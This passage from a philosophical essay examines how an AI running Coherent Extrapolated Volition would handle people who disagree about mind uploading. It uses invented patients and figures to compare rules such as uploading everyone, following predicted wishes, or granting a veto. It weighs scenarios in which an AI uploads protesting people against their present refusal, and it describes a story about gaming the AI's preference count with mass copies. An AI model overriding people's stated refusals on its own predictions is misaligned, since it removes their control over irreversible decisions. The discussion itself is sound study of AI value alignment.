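| Pessimistic, then optimistic | 0.25 | 0.625 | Accept |

If she kept hearing the two arguments in turn, her opinion would end up swinging between about one third and two thirds forever. In Yudkowsky's terms, her volition has a large spread unless the AI picks a stopping point, and by picking one the AI would decide the answer for her.

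Yudkowsky recognises that different reasonable starting definitions of volition might lead to different stable results, each best by its own standard, and he doesn't mind as long as people end up in "a Nice Place to Live". That may be good enough for choosing between two pleasant societies. Ruth has more reason to mind, because one starting point would lead her to a result that, by the standard she would reach from the other, kills her.

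The AI could ask her which order she would prefer, since Yudkowsky wants it to extrapolate people as they would wish. But she has little basis for choosing before she hears the arguments, and afterwards her choice may depend on the order in which she heard them. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) discusses this problem for any theory on which an idealised version of you determines what is valuable for you. We could choose how to idealise you without consulting your attitudes, by consulting your present attitudes, or by consulting your idealised attitudes. He finds problems with all three. The last is circular, because we would need to idealise you before we knew how to do it.

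### Whether better reflection would converge

A believer in convergence can answer that Ruth's reflection was too short. She heard two arguments, whereas the AI would give her every relevant fact and as much time as she needed. A better thinker would compare the arguments side by side, so their order would not affect her conclusion. Hayworth similarly thinks people can learn to overrule their intuitions about the self, as they learned to overrule the impression that the sun goes round the earth.

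Reflection would probably bring some agreement. In the invented example, 35 refusers changed their minds after learning facts about emulations, and ten more did so after clarifying what a word meant. Astronomers, however, had an independent fact to discover, and their observations would eventually have exposed a mistake. Better reflection might also discover the truth about personal identity if it is a fact of that kind. Otherwise, nothing outside Ruth's own attitudes would lead different lines of reflection to the same answer.

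Carlsmith explains why this matters by comparing people with an imaginary robot that has "maximise paperclips" written in a slot in its program. Engineers could give the robot more knowledge and intelligence and check that the slot stayed the same. People have no such slot; their wishes, habits and beliefs are mixed together, and on the theory he examines, their values are whatever the idealisation produces. So we can't test a method of idealisation by checking whether it preserved their true values, because we would need another method to tell us what those were.

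Full information would also change people enormously. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines, and says it would be a terrible mistake to create happy puppies instead. The present Carlsmith can't understand why. He could become this being through a process that sounds like learning, and he would then agree with it, but his agreement wouldn't show whether the being had seen something precious or had turned into an alien.

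Ruth has a special reason to be suspicious of a galaxy-sized version of herself. Carlsmith suggests that an idealised self need not be the same person as you, since some form of psychological continuity might be enough to give its attitudes authority over your values. But Ruth denies that psychological continuity makes an emulation her. She might listen to the galaxy-sized Ruth as she would to a brilliant stranger, but if the AI treated that being's opinion as her own, it would be relying on something close to the view she rejects.

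*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that reflection would produce a single answer. It argues that our values are mostly implicit and come from mechanisms that evolved at different times, work at different levels and respond to different situations, and it concludes that nobody could reduce them to one mathematical function. If that is right, Ruth may have no fixed way to weigh her fear of bodily harm against her attachment to her memories, and reflection would have to create one. Different people might still settle on the same way, since people with equally jumbled motives agree that they don't want to be tortured.

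Yudkowsky expects knowledge and better thinking to bring people's wishes closer together. A contributor to *CEV*, an online discussion of his proposal, expects agreement to become harder the further we extrapolate. People who have to share a street agree on many practical things, but they may differ wildly in who they wish they were. The contributor would therefore look for agreement among people's present wishes first and extrapolate only afterwards. Neither side can test its prediction yet. The nearest evidence comes from the philosophers who answered the teletransporter question in both 2009 and 2020. They were slightly more evenly divided the second time, though eleven years of ordinary academic life is far from ideal reflection.

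Future agreement might not show that reflection had worked, either. Hayworth predicts that by 2110, uploading will be as common as laser eye surgery is now, and nobody will ask whether the emulation is really the patient. Suppose that 40 people out of 100 upload and 60 refuse. A century later, the 60 are dead and the 40 emulations say that the procedure worked. Support has risen from 40 to 100 per cent without anybody changing their mind, and it would have done so even if uploading had killed all 40 of the original people. An AI that predicted how people would "grow up together" would have to separate the effect of better arguments from the effect of the refusers dying.

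In everyday life, Yudkowsky would accept Ruth's own decision. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, he says, "that settles it", because people are bad at predicting each other's wishes and too fond of interfering. He doesn't apply this rule to a superintelligence, which could predict Ruth's later regrets far better than a friend could. But if she would regret refusing after hearing the arguments in one order and regret accepting after hearing them in another, the AI could predict both regrets perfectly and still not know which to prevent.

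## How to act for people who still disagree

Suppose an AI extrapolates Ruth and Clara as well as anyone could and finds that they still want different things. Ruth still cares about her living brain, and Clara about her memories and character. Both sisters are dying, and the scanner is available. The AI can't avoid the decision by doing nothing, because both would then die by the weekend.

### Three possible rules

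The AI could treat everyone the same, uploading either every dying patient or none. It could follow each person's own extrapolated wish, which means scanning Clara and leaving Ruth alone. Or it could follow extrapolated wishes but never scan anyone who currently refuses.

Coherent Extrapolated Volition doesn't require one answer for everyone, because it acts only on wishes that most people would share. Nearly everyone may agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips, to use Arbital's example, but if people stay divided over uploading, they lack that kind of agreement. Yudkowsky also doesn't want to settle such splits by majority vote. He says that a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent, and that preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about.

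He illustrates this by supposing that our very distant future selves will probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That may not be a good reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably is a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have. The example works because everyone can tell which act destroys a cheesecake, but Ruth and Clara disagree about what would destroy them. Ruth thinks the scan would, while Clara thinks her illness will unless she is scanned. If the AI holds back until humanity agrees, Ruth gets what she wants and Clara dies waiting. Yudkowsky himself describes ageing and death as a present "background rule" that he would like to replace, so he can hardly regard letting an illness take its course as neutral.

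Giving everyone the same answer has another problem. It would be easiest to justify if the AI had discovered a deep fact about survival that proved one sister wrong. But extrapolation gives people the AI's knowledge, so the extrapolated Ruth would know that fact too. If she still refuses, the AI can't justify overruling her by claiming to know something she doesn't.

### What each mistake costs

If the AI uploads someone who would refuse even after full reflection, it kills her by her own standard. If it withholds the upload from someone who would accept, then by her own standard it lets her die when it could have saved her.

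Suppose 1,000 patients are dying. Of these, 300 accept the scan now and would still accept it after reflection, 500 refuse now and would still refuse, 150 refuse now but would come to accept, and 50 accept now but would come to refuse. In each group, the AI correctly predicts what nine out of ten patients would decide after reflection. Failing to save an accepter counts as 1 unit of harm, and uploading a refuser counts as 1, 5 or 10 units, depending on how much worse it is to kill someone than to let someone die. All these numbers are invented.

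| Rule | Refusers uploaded | Accepters left to die | Total cost if killing costs 1 | If it costs 5 | If it costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload everyone | 550 | 0 | 550 | 2,750 | 5,500 |
| Upload no one | 0 | 450 | 450 | 450 | 450 |
| Follow each predicted wish | 55 | 45 | 100 | 320 | 595 |
| Follow it, with a veto | 5 | 180 | 185 | 205 | 230 |

"Refusers" and "accepters" here are people who would refuse or accept after reflection. The veto protects nearly all the refusers, but the 150 patients who would have changed their minds die, and so do 30 willing patients whom the AI misjudges. The veto is the better rule if killing a refuser is more than 2.7 times as bad as failing to save an accepter. If killing a refuser is ten times as bad, an AI that relies on its predictions alone does more harm than one that never uses the scanner.

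An AI that never made a wrong prediction would make no mistakes by following each person's wish, and the veto would then lose 150 lives without saving anyone. So on these figures, the case for the veto depends on the AI being fallible. But many people would also care that 135 of the patients whom the AI correctly uploads when there is no veto would be protesting as it put them in the scanner, and the table leaves this out.

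Lost time can't explain why uploading a dying person who refuses should count as a harm of even 1. Ruth has four days left, while Clara hopes for a hundred years as an emulation, so an AI that counted only lost time would upload everybody. The reason to protect Ruth has to be the common belief that killing someone against her will is much worse than failing to save someone. Ruth may also hate the idea of a stranger with her memories going home to her children.

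The case is easier when people are healthy, because uploading someone who refuses might take 40 years of life from her, while someone who wants to be uploaded but has to wait can usually ask again.

### A refuser, an unconscious patient and a child

Ruth is awake, understands the offer and says no. The AI would leave her alone whether it followed her extrapolated wish or her present one. The microscopist also says no, but if better evidence about the scan would change her mind, the doctor can show her that evidence instead of overriding her.

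The two rules conflict when a patient would need years of study to change her mind but has only four days. If she had no veto, the AI would scan her while she protested, for reasons she could not follow. Yudkowsky's rule that a friend's refusal settles the matter doesn't bind a superintelligence, but the patient can't tell a superintelligence that understands her from one that is mistaken. Doctors already accept a similar limit. In many countries, a competent adult may refuse a blood transfusion even if she will die without it and her doctor is sure she is making a mistake.

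The AI could also treat present consent as enough and scan everyone who says yes. Of the 1,000 patients, it would then let 150 accepters die instead of 180, but it would upload 50 refusers instead of 5. Yudkowsky imagines giving Fred a genie that explains why his wish is dangerous, then grants it anyway when Fred indignantly insists. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between killing Fred that way and shooting him. Someone who puts more weight on autonomy will reply that a lucid woman should not lose her only chance of rescue because a machine predicts she would regret it.

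An unconscious patient who left no instructions can neither consent nor refuse. She will die if the AI requires consent, but if it requires only that she hasn't refused, the decision depends on its prediction of whether she would accept uploading. Let *q* be the probability that she would accept after reflection, and let *k* be the harm of uploading someone who would refuse, where the harm of not uploading someone who would accept is 1. The expected harm is (1 − *q*) × *k* if the AI scans her and *q* if it doesn't, so it should scan her only if *q* is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1). This threshold is 50 per cent if *k* is 1, 83 per cent if it is 5, and 91 per cent if it is 10. If the AI knows only that 45 per cent of such patients would accept, it should not scan her at any of these values of *k*. Her husband may remember that she once signed up for cryonics, but even that would not be conclusive,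 since many cryonicists don't think an upload would be them.

The doctors could also let her die and then preserve her brain. Ruth's standard would not count this as killing anyone, and a rescue would still be possible by Clara's. It would also fit Yudkowsky's advice to leave options open when a person's volition is unclear. But somebody would eventually have to decide whether to run an emulation, and by then the people who knew her might be dead. In an article in Extropy, Hanson expected many of the first uploads to be cryonics patients, if it became easier to get legal permission to dissect their brains and experiment on them. He suggested that cryonics patients might want to give explicit permission to become uploads. If silence counted as permission, the people who had said nothing would be the most convenient subjects for those experiments.

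A dying six-year-old can speak, but she can't yet understand the choice. To extrapolate her wishes, the AI has to imagine her growing up, and the result may depend on who raises her. She might become a refuser if Ruth did and an accepter if Clara did. Yudkowsky raises a more basic difficulty with infants, which is that nothing in a six-month-old's mind specifies that she should become an adult human. An AI that consulted only her volition might therefore turn her into a vastly enhanced infant. He thinks other people's wishes may have to count here, and that a future society might require a six-year-old to grow into an eighteen-year-old before deciding what to become next.

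The dying girl could reach eighteen only as an emulation, so waiting for her to decide would mean uploading her first. Hanson doubted that early technology could upload a child's brain and model its development correctly, so the emulation might remain at the age of six and never become competent to judge what the AI had done.

Her parents could decide for her, but courts sometimes overrule parents who refuse a transfusion for their child. A judge can overrule them without settling a philosophical dispute, because everyone agrees that the child who leaves hospital is the one who came in. A judge who ordered an upload would have to assume that the pattern view or something like it was true. A judge who forbade an upload that both parents wanted would have to be willing to let their daughter die if the parents were right.

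### Whether anyone defends forced uploading

Some people fear that advocates of uploading want to impose it on everybody. In one online exchange, a critic complained that prominent futurists wanted to force digital life on people. The critic also argued that uploading was probably impossible, partly because no scan could record enough of the body and nobody could verify the result. A commenter replied that the critic had mixed up three claims: that uploading is impossible, that it is bad for people who want it, and that it is bad to force it on people. The commenter said that nobody disputed the last claim and that none of the writers the critic cited had proposed uploading anyone by force. Someone can look forward to the settlement of Mars, and even expect most future humans to live there, without wanting to send anybody against their will.

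The critic answered that people might be forced in other ways, such as having to support digital minds they had never wanted or watching a minority claim the resources of space. The commenter agreed that someone who made an enormous number of copies should not collect a basic income for each of them, but pointed out that a person who only moves from a body to a computer takes nobody else's share. The commenter added that if the critic wanted governments to prevent willing people from uploading, it was the critic who wanted to impose a preference on others.

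The commenter was right that predicting or wanting uploads is different from forcing people to upload. But an AI could force people to upload even if nobody had planned it. Yudkowsky includes compulsory uploading in his list of possible shocks. He doesn't recommend it, but he refuses to write a guarantee against it into the AI's starting design. He points out that many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, including some abolitionists who would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. He says that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights himself, he would get at least three wrong.

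He does suggest that a "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome before the AI begins, and could approve or reject it but not change it. This might not protect Ruth. A judge who agreed with Clara might see a world in which everyone had been uploaded and conclude that everyone had been saved.

### Letting people differ

The obvious alternative to a collective answer is to give each person authority over her own fate. One of Yudkowsky's questioners, who came to describe himself as a pure libertarian, wanted to start with this arrangement. Yudkowsky replied that humanity might well choose it eventually, but that it would be a bad starting point. A collective procedure can decide to hand power to individuals, but once each person's volition governs only that person, nobody has the authority to rewrite the rules about how people affect one another. Any mistake the programmers made in those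 rules would be permanent. The programmers would also have to decide once and for all who counts as an individual. And Yudkowsky doubts that people would want to live without ever affecting each other against their will, since so much of human life depends on such effects.

His concern for keeping decisions reversible also supports letting people refuse uploading, at least for now. If humanity later decides that everybody should be uploaded, the AI can still upload healthy refusers then. But if it scans them now, by their own standard it can never bring them back. Nor can it bring back Clara if she dies while humanity is deciding. Until then, scanning people who want it and leaving the others alone would avoid both permanent mistakes, provided that the patients can speak for themselves.

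Another of Yudkowsky's arguments supports the same conclusion. He asks what advice he would give to terrorists who were programming a superintelligence and sincerely wanted not to ruin the future, and then tries to follow that advice himself. He also deletes the adviser's name from any advice, so nobody can recommend that the AI simply obey them. Clara and Ruth can each tolerate the advice the other would give. Ruth would presumably tell programmers who agreed with Clara not to scan people who refuse, and Clara would tell programmers who agreed with Ruth not to stop people who accept.

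A stricter refuser might object that accepters are killing themselves by mistake and need protection. As a general rule, she is advising us to save people from fatal philosophical errors whatever they say. A programmer who agreed with Clara could follow the same rule and upload the refuser against her will.

Separate choices still affect other people. Clara's emulation might compete with Ruth's daughter for work, or claim money the daughter expected to inherit. The critic in the online exchange suggested that groups who disagreed about digital minds could divide the star systems between them. Hanson thought it would be unwise to send uploads away, because neighbouring nations and segregated classes fight more often than groups who live and work together. He preferred to integrate them. If politicians felt they had to act, he wanted them to tax uploads and copies rather than ban them, and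 to give the money to the people who would otherwise lose out. That would compensate the daughter for lower wages, but it wouldn't address the objection of someone who thinks uploads are unconscious machines.

### Copies and the counting of preferences

If the AI gave one answer for everyone, the number of people on each side could matter, and emulations would be easy to copy. Of the 1,000 patients, 550 would refuse after reflection and 450 would accept. If one accepter became an emulation and made 101 copies of herself, there would be 551 accepters, though no refuser had changed her mind.

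Hanson explained why something like this might happen without anyone intending it. An emulation needs no childhood or training, so the population could grow as fast as factories could build the hardware. Someone who was happy to be copied, and whose copies would work for low wages, would soon have far more copies than someone reluctant. Many people would hate to create a copy that would probably run out of money and be switched off, but Hanson expected evolution to favour those who regarded losing a copy as little worse than getting drunk and forgetting a party. He didn't say that people who accept uploading would come to outnumber those who refuse it, but it seems to follow, since refusers can reproduce only by having children. He did tell people unwilling to be copied many times to expect "a rich but marginalized lineage".

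Somebody could also do this on purpose. In the short story *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, the villain Dr. Evil learns that a rival team will run Coherent Extrapolated Volition in a week. He uploads himself and makes a trillion copies, giving each a unique experience so that the AI won't treat them as one person. The rest of humanity ends up with less than 1 per cent of the total weight. Arbital's rule of counting only people who exist at the time doesn't prevent this, because the copies already exist by then.

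The commenters proposed several fixes. The AI could count only the people alive in some earlier year, such as 2000, but then someone could ask why it should reward groups that grew quickly before 2000 and not those that grew afterwards. It could ignore increases that people caused deliberately, but another commenter imagined a scientist who had innocently split himself into trillions of copies to test different hypotheses and had not yet merged them when the AI counted. The AI could include everyone who might have existed, but it would then need a definition of a human mind, and whoever wrote the definition could influence the result.

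Treating votes like an inheritance seems more promising. A person and their copies could share one vote, as an heir's children share his portion, so Dr. Evil would gain no votes by copying himself. But if Clara's emulation made nine copies and all ten lived apart for a century, they might disagree about everything, and giving each a tenth of a vote would begin to seem unfair.

Choosing a voting rule would also be hard without taking sides about what an emulation is. The vet would give Clara's ten emulations no votes, because he thinks they feel nothing. Ruth thinks they are conscious but that none of them is Clara, so she has good reason to count them as ten new people with ten votes. Someone who thinks Clara continues as all ten could more easily justify giving her a single vote. A rule based on Ruth's view might therefore help accepters outvote Ruth.

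A veto over her own uploading would protect someone who refuses it under any voting rule, because a trillion emulations can't consent on her behalf. They could still outvote her on taxes, or on whether hospitals should keep treating biological patients.

### Asking an emulation

To follow Ruth's extrapolated wish, the AI has to find out what that wish is. It could scan her without damaging her brain, run the emulation for a thousand subjective years in a good library, and then ask it. In another online discussion, one participant argued that emulation would remove the guesswork from extrapolation, since we could make people smarter and see what they came to value. Others replied that trying to make an emulation smarter might accidentally change its preferences.

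The emulation would also have an interest in the answer to the question of uploading. It has a strong motive to conclude that emulations are conscious and deserve rights, and believing that it is Ruth may make its life easier. If it says after a thousand years that uploading is survival, it may have understood something or merely got used to its situation. The engineers could hide from it that it is an emulation, but an AI is supposed to extrapolate people as if they knew more, not less.

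Both sides could object to running the emulation. If people can branch, as some accepters believe, the AI has already uploaded Ruth without her consent, and if it stops the program once it has an answer, it kills one of the two people she has become. By Ruth's account, it has created a new person with her memories, questioned that person for a thousand years and then killed them. The vet would think no one had been harmed and could accept the emulation's answer as a forecast of what Ruth would say, but the microscopist would doubt even that forecast.

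The AI could use a simpler model that isn't sentient. Yudkowsky thinks it might still predict humanity as a whole quite well, even if it became worse at predicting individuals. For example, the AI might be 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree to some proposal. That could be enough to choose a common policy, but it would not show whether Ruth would agree. He also worries that a ban on sentient models might bias the extrapolation, for example on what counts as a sentient simulation, which is the question the vet's refusal depends on.

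Yudkowsky allows that the AI might learn to predict people and then predict that they don't want a machine without a soul to predict them. In that case, he expects the attempt to fail harmlessly. Ruth, unlike an unconscious patient, could state that objection now. If she forbids the AI to model her at all, it can't work out her extrapolated wish without overriding her, so it has only her spoken answer to go on.
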